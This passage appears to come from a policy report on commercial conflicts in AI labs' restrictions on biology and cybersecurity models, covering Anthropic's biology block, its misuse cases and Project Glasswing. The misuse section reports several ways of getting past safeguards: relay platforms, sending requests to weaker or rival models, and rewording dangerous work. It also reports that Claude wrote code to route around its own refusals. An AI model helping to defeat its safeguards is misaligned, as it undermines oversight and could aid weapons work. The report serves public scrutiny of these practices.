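Anthropic used two models: Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners, and Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. When each model worked on 13 targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound to their targets, compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's. Each model produced 30 designs per target, so about 104 of Mythos Preview's 390 designs succeeded and about 88 of Opus 4.8's 390 did. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. On TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation that several expert groups had struggled with, Opus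 4.8 succeeded and Mythos Preview failed.

So in August outside researchers may have been missing much less than the announcements suggest, at least for this task. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, but Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 that way on only three targets, so the two models can't be compared fairly under that setup. The small gap also weakens the safety case for blocking this task in the stronger model, because an attacker could use the weaker one. That argument says little about virology, where the stronger model may be far ahead.

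The gap may have grown since then. Anthropic reports that nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs bound across 12 targets, its best rate so far. It gave no figure for Opus 5, the model it was sending everyone else's biology questions to. That figure would show how much a blocked researcher loses, and the company could probably produce it in a few weeks.

Safety testing justifies some of this in-house use, including part of the binder experiment, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic is pursuing the June drug candidates. In its favour, the company itself disclosed the difference in access. It also shared its prompts and experimental data, so other protein designers could copy its method with whatever model they had.

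### Is Anthropic competing with drug companies?

To support his claim that Anthropic doesn't compete with drug companies, Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that it runs no clinical trials for now and concentrates on needs the industry would not address. He said Anthropic set this boundary partly because of concern about competition.

The reply is partly fair. A company that runs no trials can't sell a drug, and Anthropic notes that minibinders are not a standard type of medicine. But many biotech companies never bring a drug to market. They find a promising molecule and sell or license it to a larger firm. Kauderer-Abrams compared Anthropic's mix of in-house and outside laboratory work to that of most biotech companies. If Anthropic also sells or licenses its candidates, it competes with these smaller firms, which have less money than the big drug makers to keep operating while a block lasts.

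The targets also fit poorly with the promise to work on neglected needs. The June targets included immune checkpoints and growth-factor receptors, which are among the most crowded and lucrative areas of cancer medicine. TNFα is the target of Humira, one of the best-selling drugs ever. Anthropic had a good scientific reason to pick well-known proteins in August, because it could compare its results with published ones. It is less clear why the company would investigate drug candidates against well-known targets if it intends to avoid competing with the industry. Anthropic also says it wants Claude to run the whole drug-development process, for every type of drug. The boundary at clinical trials could therefore be temporary, as the words "for now" suggest.

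Two people familiar with Anthropic's work told Reuters that the company has a trust problem with customers, because drug makers may fear that it will learn from their competing programmes. Anthropic walls off their data, but its safety rules briefly made the worry worse. With Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse. It promised not to train on the data, to use it only for safety, and to log every time a person looked at it. Drug companies still had to trust a possible competitor with a month of their research questions.

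Anthropic has since offered a better arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers keep the data in cloud storage that they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn, and in the meantime eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. That removes much of the risk for large companies. Anthropic may still learn who is working on what from applications for looser biology safeguards, so the people who read them should have no contact with those who run the drug programmes.

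### The tests applied to the biology block

Anthropic does worst on the exemption test. Its protein designers used a model for drug work while outside protein designers could not, an advantage that lasted about two months, until the first outsiders joined the access programme. Nothing suggests that the company wrote the rule to gain this advantage. To avoid that suspicion, a company could limit its drug programmes to the version of the model available to outside professionals and reserve the unrestricted version for its safety testers.

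The rule's scope looks better. In June it caught schoolwork and questions about blood tests, which a rule meant to hold back rival drug makers wouldn't need to cover. Later versions admit commercial drug developers who pass the vetting. The weak point is molecular design, a category that includes both making dangerous molecules and the ordinary work of a biotech company. Anthropic hasn't shown publicly how much of that category carries serious risk.

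In June an anonymous biologist complained in the Cremieux guest post *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that nobody outside the company could inspect the tests behind its biology block. The biologist instead examined a biology benchmark that Anthropic had released and found apparent mistakes within an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were from mice. The biologist admitted that some of these criticisms might be wrong. The post's sponsor, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI companies, so it has its own commercial interests. Mistakes in a public benchmark don't prove that the secret tests are bad, but they are a reason not to assume those tests are good.

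Mowshowitz, a friendlier reader, made a related complaint about newer evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biology risk threshold, but he asked what result would have shown that it had. Unless Anthropic specifies that result in advance, commercial interests can influence the decision without anyone breaking a rule.

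The access programme's timing can be explained without a conflict of interest. Anthropic promised the programme in the "coming weeks", but it took about two months. The delay could have been caused by the US government's export controls, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for some weeks from June, or by the work of building the programme with that same government. Anthropic publicly announced the programme in the same month as the Novo Nordisk partnership and shortly before the share sale, but had promised it in June.

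Anthropic had a narrower option in cybersecurity, where its partners got Mythos 5 on launch day because it had been vetting them since April. It had no similar list of biologists ready. It could have foreseen the need for one when planning to release a model with strong biology skills, and its large life-sciences team put it in a good position to start early. The strongest defence of the delay is that a mistake in biology can be harder to undo than one in software, so the vetting should take longer.

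The block hurt Anthropic commercially, but less than an outright refusal would have, because blocked questions went to a weaker Anthropic model and the company often kept the customer. Anthropic also made those weaker models cheaper for biologists. It offers up to $50,000 in free credits per research project, and its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced 20 partners for the credit scheme. Still, Kauderer-Abrams says that Anthropic sees its biggest opportunity to benefit the world in the life sciences. A company interested only in money would be unlikely to restrict its best product in that field unless it feared liability.

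The public block therefore looks mainly like a rushed precaution. But Anthropic has not justified the head start for its own drug work.

### AlphaFold 3: a restriction with a stated commercial motive

Google DeepMind had a similar conflict two years earlier. Its AlphaFold programs predict a protein's 3D shape from its amino acid sequence, and the company published the code for the second version in 2021. In May 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson and colleagues in Nature, described the next version. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs, which made it far more valuable commercially.

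Isomorphic Labs helped develop AlphaFold 3. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Isomorphic and DeepMind, and Demis Hassabis leads both. A few months before the AlphaFold 3 paper was published, Isomorphic had signed research deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could bring it almost $3 billion if everything succeeded.

The paper came without the code. Other scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only on a website, for non-commercial work, with a daily limit on predictions. The website accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so scientists couldn't test a new drug-like molecule against a protein, which is what a drug developer most wants to do. DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 experts, including specialists in biosecurity. But Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science work, also told Nature's reporters that it had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue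 commercial drug discovery.

AlphaFold 3 is an unusually clear case because a senior executive stated a commercial motive, so outsiders don't have to infer one. DeepMind could have defended the limit on small molecules on safety grounds alone, since nerve agents are small molecules that bind to a protein. Outsiders would then have had great difficulty telling which motive mattered.

Hundreds of scientists signed a letter to Nature protesting that nobody could check or build on the results without the code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's organisers, had reviewed the paper for the journal and asked for the code, but didn't get it. Days later, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, and academics could apply for the model's weights.

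The later rules fit the scope test poorly. An approved academic could now study any small molecule, while a drug company could not use the program at all. A biosecurity rule would more naturally separate trustworthy users from untrustworthy ones, or dangerous molecules from harmless ones. DeepMind's rules mainly separated Isomorphic's competitors from everybody else. Companies often sell their inventions and have no obligation to give them to rivals, but presenting a commercial licence as a safety measure is a problem.

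Competitors soon made the restriction less important. The startup Chai Discovery released a comparable program in September 2024, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could use freely. If the restriction had any safety benefit, it probably lasted about half a year. Isomorphic has kept its newer work closed. In February 2026 it reported strong results from a private drug-design system without explaining how it works. Even with exclusive tools, the company has delayed its goal of reaching clinical trials to the end of 2026, according to Reuters.

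Anthropic does fairly well on scope compared with DeepMind, because its programme accepts the commercial drug developers that DeepMind shut out. DeepMind did better on disclosure, because it published a paper detailed enough for competitors to rebuild its software, while Anthropic's announcements are not detailed enough for anyone to rebuild Mythos.

### OpenAI's biology model and its access rules

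OpenAI also reserves some biology capabilities for approved users. In April 2026, it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to vetted organisations. A separate scheme, described in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives some institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's general models. OpenAI assesses each applicant's governance and its biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

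Only institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI can take part in that scheme. This condition has a safety rationale, because a contract lets the company identify the user and gives it legal remedies for misuse. But it also forces a careful laboratory with no contract to become a customer before OpenAI will consider it. A free agreement with the same legal duties would protect the public equally well. The commercial condition therefore needs a better justification under the narrowness test than OpenAI has given.

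Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invested $180 million of his own money in Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing. OpenAI then built a model with Retro for redesigning proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells, and did not release it to the public. When MIT Technology Review reported the project in January 2025, OpenAI told the magazine that Altman was not directly involved in the work and that his outside investments don't influence its decisions.

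The objection to this arrangement is much like the one to Anthropic's in-house work. A company with a tie to the developer got a tool that its competitors couldn't buy. The research may well be worthwhile, and some company has to be the first partner. But Altman's personal stake makes the choice of partner harder to defend than it would have been if OpenAI had invited applications.

The developers are also paying for public biosecurity work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, compared with £100 million from the government. Google DeepMind will work with the lab and seek to provide trusted access to its models. The lab aims to speed up the search for medicines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It could end up helping to judge the risks of products sold by its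 largest funders.

### Should DNA companies have to screen their orders?

In June 2026 AI developers wrote to Congress to ask for a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A laboratory can send such a company a genetic sequence and receive the physical DNA by post. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Many American suppliers already do this, but largely by choice.

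The letter is poor evidence of AI developers' sincerity because the proposal would cost them very little and could benefit them. DNA companies would pay for the software and the staff, though Anthropic would bear a little of the cost as a customer, since outside companies made the proteins in its August experiment. Developers would benefit if screening made lawmakers less worried about their models. OpenAI also has investments in biosecurity firms, which could gain from new rules.

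The case for mandatory screening is still strong. An attacker needs DNA to turn a virus design into a virus, so screening can stop them whichever AI model produced the design. Biological work doesn't always require a huge model. Hindustan Times describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which specialised genome models helped to design 16 working viruses that kill the bacterium E. coli. Restrictions on Claude or ChatGPT wouldn't affect such models. The research organisation RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough and includes ingredient screening among several layers of defence.

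Voluntary screening also has gaps. In 2024, MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that all but two had sent them. Suppliers have a familiar conflict of interest, because they lose a sale whenever they turn down an order. A careful supplier also pays for checks that a careless competitor skips. A law requiring those checks would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies that sell in the United States.

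An attacker could get around a legal requirement to screen DNA orders by ordering from a country without such a law, splitting a sequence among several suppliers or buying a machine that makes DNA on a laboratory bench. The law would have to cover these machines and give suppliers a way to compare suspicious orders. Screening would also flag some legitimate orders, so vaccine researchers might face delays from the DNA supplier as well as from the AI model.

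AI is also making screening harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to rewrite toxins with unfamiliar sequences but similar shapes. Existing screening software missed many of them. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work, so screening can keep up if someone keeps improving it.

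AI developers could pay for part of that improvement. Anthropic already tests whether its models can help people get past DNA screening, and the anonymous biologist lists this among the tests whose contents outsiders can't see. Anthropic could share the results in confidence with the companies that write the screening software, along with any sequences that got through. That would cost more than signing a letter, and DNA companies could start using the results before Congress passes a law.

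## Who decides that a scientist's use of a model is suspicious?

A rule that blocks biology questions applies to everyone, but enforcing it means deciding that a particular scientist looks suspicious. At Anthropic, the company's own threat intelligence team decides this. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five of the team's biology cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report that also covers hacking, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, it was the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm.

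### The five cases

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread and evade immunity. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked all of their requests, but Anthropic investigated further because it was worried by the combination of the subject and the institute.

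Anthropic found a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent their traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no record of the content. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities.

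The operator was back within days. The platform then began sending biology questions to more permissive models, and its developer added an automatic test that failed if Claude received a question it would normally refuse. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also went ahead, and Claude helped edit its results.

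Anthropic could therefore make it harder for these scientists to get help from Claude, but it couldn't stop them from getting help elsewhere. Anthropic didn't name the other companies, so outsiders can't ask them what their models answered or why. A company with a more permissive model may have judged the same question harmless or thought its model too weak to help much, so it wasn't necessarily careless.

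In the second case, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The plan included mutations linked to airborne spread, and the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest models and have lighter safeguards.

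The third case concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. A reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The applicant proposed to delete a gene that helps the virus evade immunity and confirm in mice that this weakened the virus. The classifier allowed the request because the aim was a weaker virus, although Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could help someone make a stronger one.

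The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built an atlas of venom peptides (small protein fragments) and a program for turning them into painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The atlas also included starting points for molecules that paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, mostly for therapy, and told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The classifier mostly let both researchers work. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

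Some press reports gave a different impression. The headline of Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* fits the first case but not the last three, in which Claude did most of what the users asked before Anthropic banned them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic never claimed.

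Anthropic did not name the institutions, countries, agents or techniques because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. The company blocks China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, but it didn't say which countries these scientists worked in. Withholding these details protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents other virologists from looking up the research and judging it for themselves.

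### How much rested on the science?

All five researchers got around Anthropic's rule against use from unsupported countries. The cases differ more in the other grounds for suspicion.

| Research | Institution | Concealment beyond location | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Military institute | Fake accounts, no record of content | Blocked the original requests |
| Bird flu | Credible, with no military tie mentioned | Private email, random username | Kept the work on weaker models |
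| Orthopoxvirus | State-associated laboratory | Random email address, shared reseller account | Let it through |
| Venom peptides | State-supported programme | None described | Mostly let it through |
| Toxin redesign | National research programme | Vague names in progress reports | Mostly let it through |

In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's stated reason for the bans was its location rule, which applies whatever the research topic, so a geologist in the same country would also break it by using Claude.

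A hidden location is also weak evidence of harmful intent, because anyone in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether their work is harmless or dangerous. Anthropic's own figures support this. It searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The vague names in the toxin case are better evidence, since nobody needs them to get past a location block. But the researcher was hiding the real names from readers of the progress reports, and scientists keep unpublished results secret for ordinary reasons such as patents.

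A military affiliation mattered in the chikungunya case. Dnews, a Greek news site, points out that armed forces in many countries fund infectious disease research, partly because these diseases threaten their personnel. Anthropic answers that scientists can work for a weapons programme without realising it. It cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

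That is true, but it creates a problem for anyone under suspicion. Anthropic also argues that sophisticated actors make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If a scientist's innocent purpose and sincerity count for little, almost nothing he types to Claude can clear him, and evidence from outside the conversation has to settle the matter.

The science matters most in the chikungunya and bird flu cases, because those researchers planned to give viruses dangerous traits. The venom project would look like normal drug discovery if it came from a university in a supported country.

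### How other scientists read the cases

The journal Science asked outside experts about the report, and they disagreed. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, said that many of the experiments, if not all, were essentially basic biology, according to Dnews. Virologists often put mutations that already occur in nature into a suitable virus, or into a pseudovirus (an artificial stand-in), to see what the mutations do. Andersen also complains that Claude can block even a comparison of the genomes of two Ebola strains.

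Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays on risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, took the cases as serious warnings. In *Anthropic Park* he argued that the chikungunya work could produce nothing useful and that the only reason to do it today is to threaten or do harm. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, and even Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments.

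He made a better argument in *Anthropic Park 2*, where he pointed out that scientists normally establish trust by saying who they are. He complained that none of the experts Science interviewed had mentioned the hidden identities. But Dnews reports that Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, did discuss them. Koblentz wasn't surprised that a researcher in a blocked country would disguise his location, since many scientists now rely on AI.

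Koblentz also said that nobody could determine from these cases whether the research was linked to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would look at the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has an active programme. Outsiders can't check any of this without names. As evidence of active programmes, Anthropic had cited a US intelligence assessment in August that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. That is a reason to be wary of certain countries, but it is very weak evidence about any one virologist who works there.

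Wain-Hobson approvingly quoted a warning that he attributed to the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. The writer accepts that the cases aren't evidence of an imminent attack, but is "very, very worried" about AI that speeds up advanced biology at a time when the United States depends on foreign drug ingredients and trust in public health is falling. The warning may be by the physician Céline Gounder, who used "I am very, very worried" as a heading in *Anthropic report* (2026). Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, went further, telling The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026) that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools this capable in biology.

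Others were more concerned about Anthropic's power. One academic in the Science article worried that companies could decide a type of research was dangerous and "just shut it down". David Gillum of Arizona State University asked how much authority private technology companies should have over which research AI may support. The chikungunya group's research continued after the bans, so a single company can't yet shut much down. A shutdown would be more realistic if all the leading developers adopted the same rules and told one another whom they suspected. Anthropic has already shared its findings on the platform with other AI companies.

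Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London want governments to regulate who can use powerful models for biology. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic but did not work on the report, would rather companies keep disclosing real incidents and improving their safeguards. She also warned that people may be overestimating how much today's models could help with misuse.

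People who think the companies do too little also object to leaving the decision to them. According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar complained that the United States was counting on AI corporations to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. In October the virologist Angela Rasmussen argued in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* that AI firms should not regulate themselves.

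### Broken rules, dangerous research and uplift

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that the scientists broke Anthropic's rules, that their research was dangerous, and that Claude gave them uplift. The evidence differs greatly from one claim to the next.

The claim about broken rules is the strongest because Anthropic can see connection data and account details, and matching a user to a relay or a banned group of accounts requires little judgment about biology. Outsiders still have to rely on the company's account, but none of the scientists mentioned above disputed the claim. Other AI companies that received Anthropic's findings could check some of them against their own records.

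The danger of the research is harder to assess, but Anthropic didn't write at least one of the relevant standards. The US health department formally banned "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the summer, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026). Wain-Hobson says that American rules already forbid using federal money for work like the chikungunya project. An American funding rule doesn't bind a foreign laboratory, but it shows that concern about such experiments extends beyond Anthropic. To apply the rule properly, a reviewer would need to know which strain and mutations the scientists planned to use and how they would contain the virus.

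Even Anthropic's account leaves room for doubt. In the grant application, the scientists proposed to enhance the chikungunya virus, but in later documents they emphasised that the changes made it lose functions. They may have reworded the same dangerous work to get it past safeguards, or they may have ended up doing something safer. A virologist who could read the application and the later documents in confidence might be able to tell which.

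The evidence for uplift is the weakest. Anthropic can read what Claude wrote, but nobody tested how far the scientists would have got without it. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that Claude had given limited, mainly clerical help. But it counted "study ideation and design" as part of that help, and many scientists would consider this the most creative part of their job. In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude probably saved the applicant days of writing, but the laboratory would still have had to win the grant and do the experiments.

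Wain-Hobson writes that Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, told reporters that people could have achieved, without AI, every example he had seen from Anthropic. Eloit added that AI puts such methods within reach of more people and could discover entirely new ways to make a virus more virulent. Wain-Hobson notes that scientists published experiments of the bird flu type in 2012 and 2013. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy thought that current chatbots had not transformed the threat from biological weapons, though models specialised in biology might.

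In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but that the tools can't invent a new virus from scratch or replace the materials needed to make one.

According to Dnews, biosecurity experts worry less about top virologists who work faster with AI than about people with little training who use it to acquire skills that would otherwise take years. None of Anthropic's five cases involves such a novice, so they are poor evidence about the danger its classifier was built to prevent, whatever they show about state laboratories. Anthropic is fairly careful about this and does not take the cases as evidence that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat.

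### Did anyone blame Anthropic's business interests?

Dnews and Wain-Hobson relay scientists' comments from Science, none of which tied the report to Anthropic's biotechnology business or its coming share sale. Political commentators came closer to making that connection. Eastman (2026), in *Anthropic’s Wet Lab Raises Questions as AI Safety Warnings Mount*, discussed the company's laboratory, its warnings and its planned share sale together. RedState's *Anthropic Warned AI Could Kill Us All* (2026), an article about discoveries in that laboratory, quoted the misuse report. Before the report came out, an opinion piece in Common Dreams objected to any company disclosing a risk of catastrophe and then selling shares before a public authority could evaluate the risk.

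The report's timing is weak evidence that Anthropic published it to impress investors. Anthropic was preparing its share sale at the time, but it had published similar reports in March, August and November 2025. It also disclosed that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude had helped write code for getting around its own refusals. A company that only wanted to impress investors would probably have left out these embarrassing details.

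Anthropic's biology business gives it little reason to single out virologists, because its laboratory doesn't handle pathogens that can infect humans, according to a company statement quoted by RedState. Its work overlaps more with that of the users in the toxin cases, since Anthropic also designs proteins. But those users were in countries where it had already chosen not to sell, and nothing suggests that it saw them as competitors.

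Anthropic's commercial interest is easier to see in the remedy it recommends. It concludes that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities, and that developers must verify users and retain some data. It was already setting up such a programme, and its data retention had worried drug companies. The report therefore helps justify policies that some customers disliked. The policies may still be right, and the platform that kept no record of its content is a good argument for retention. But none of the five researchers had gone through vetting, so the cases can't show how well vetting would work against a state laboratory with a respectable civilian front.

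### Notice and appeal

Anthropic doesn't mention whether it told any of the five researchers why it had banned them, or whether any of them appealed. An appeal would probably have done little good. A researcher banned for hiding his location could win only by showing that he wasn't where Anthropic thought he was, so the company could be right about the ban without anyone testing its suspicion that his research was dangerous.

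Being suspected can harm a scientist more than losing an account. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic passed its findings to government authorities, and restoring an account would not undo that. The scientists can't easily defend themselves in public, because they would first have to identify themselves as the people in the report.

Anthropic has good reasons to limit what a banned user learns, since a full explanation would have taught the platform's operator which mistakes to avoid next time. But it could tell users which rule they had broken without revealing how it found out. It could also keep the location rule separate from any finding about biology, and let a biologist who had no part in the investigation hear appeals against the biology finding. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires social networks to give reasons when they close an account and to handle complaints about the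 closure. But lawmakers wrote it for services that host users' posts, and it may not cover a private conversation with a model.

A proper appeal matters most to scientists in countries where Anthropic does sell Claude. Suppose an American virologist is developing a chikungunya vaccine with an army laboratory. Her requests could trigger the same classifier, and her military partner could raise the same suspicion, but she would not have broken any location rule. Anthropic would therefore have to base a ban on its interpretation of her research. None of Anthropic's five examples involves a scientist like her or anyone its team investigated and then cleared, so outsiders cannot estimate how often it suspects the wrong person.

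## Cybersecurity: who gets a model judged too dangerous to release?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got similar tools.

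In biology, Anthropic blocked a subject for almost everyone before working out whom to exempt, but with Mythos Preview it chose the exempt organisations first. Several of them own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power or sell its models, so it had a conflict of interest in choosing them.

### What Anthropic claimed and offered

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary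 user's access into complete control of the machine.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Mythos also turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. This skill is probably more worrying than finding the flaws. Writing a working attack normally takes experts a lot of time, and attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of known flaws, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

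Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) processed as input and $125 per million generated as output.

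On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) lists Samsung, NATO, the identity-software company Okta and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA among the new members. Sources told CyberScoop that the security firms Netskope and Rubrik had also joined (*Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*).

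### Partners with a stake in Anthropic

At least six of the eleven launch partners have invested in Anthropic, and most of these investors also supply it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* and Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* took their figures mainly from the company's share-sale filings. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) covers an earlier deal with Microsoft and Nvidia. Before Glasswing began, Anthropic listed JPMorganChase among the many investors in a $30 billion funding round.

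| Partner | Investment in Anthropic | What it supplies | Sells Claude? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | At least $110 billion of computing | Yes | Hindustan Times |
| Google | About $23 billion | At least $114.5 billion of computing | Yes | Hindustan Times |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion pledged in 2025, $1 billion in November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion of computing | Yes | Business Standard, Financial Express, Hindustan Times |
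| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion pledged in 2025, $10 billion in November 2026 | Chips | No sales reported | Business Standard, Financial Express |
| Broadcom | $1 billion in November 2026 | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | No sales reported | Financial Express, Hindustan Times |
| JPMorganChase | Joined the $30 billion round | Nothing reported | No sales reported | Anthropic |

Some of this money came after April. Five of the eleven were already investors at the launch, and Broadcom became one in November. The Linux Foundation has a different tie, because $2.5 million of Anthropic's donations went through it.

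The three cloud companies matter most to Anthropic. According to its filing, sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned its reliance on so few companies could cause conflicts of interest. The warning was about Anthropic's own access to computing power, but the same dependence would make it hard to refuse these companies access to Mythos. Google and Amazon receive non-voting shares, but they could still apply pressure as suppliers.

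Even so, the overlap is weak evidence of favouritism. Usually only the company that maintains a program can send a fix to everyone who uses it, and a few large companies maintain the programs that most people use. Someone with no interest in Anthropic would also have put Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon near the top of the list. We'd learn more from marginal cases, such as an investor that got in despite having little important software, or a maintainer of important software that applied but didn't get in.

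JPMorganChase comes closest to the first description. It was the only bank among the named launch partners, and other organisations don't run their computers on its software. But an attack on such a large bank could hurt millions of people, and the project was also meant to protect banking systems. To check for the second kind of case, outsiders would need a list of the organisations Anthropic turned down, which it has not published.

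### What partners gain

The main benefit is the chance to repair flaws early. CyberScoop reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

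A partner could also learn about flaws in a rival's product. Anthropic expected partners to use the model to test finished programs without seeing the source code, which a company can do with a competitor's program as easily as with its own. Nothing suggests that any partner has misused such knowledge, but two Glasswing partners, Google and Microsoft, have fought over a flaw before. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reports that in 2015 Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product before Microsoft had repaired it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment.

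Security firms can also use access as a selling point. The software-security vendor Cycode announced as company news that it had been admitted to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a separate scheme for vetted security work. Established security firms had a special reason to want access to Mythos, because cybersecurity shares fell when the press revealed in March that Anthropic was testing it, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) reports. A firm on the partner list could tell customers and shareholders that it had the new tool, while competitors had to explain how they would manage without it.

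The cloud companies may gain even if they never advertise their access. According to Just Security, schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford strong defences may move to services run by the few large companies with early access to powerful models. That would make many of them safer, but it would also send more customers to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could then sell them Claude.

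### What the developers gain

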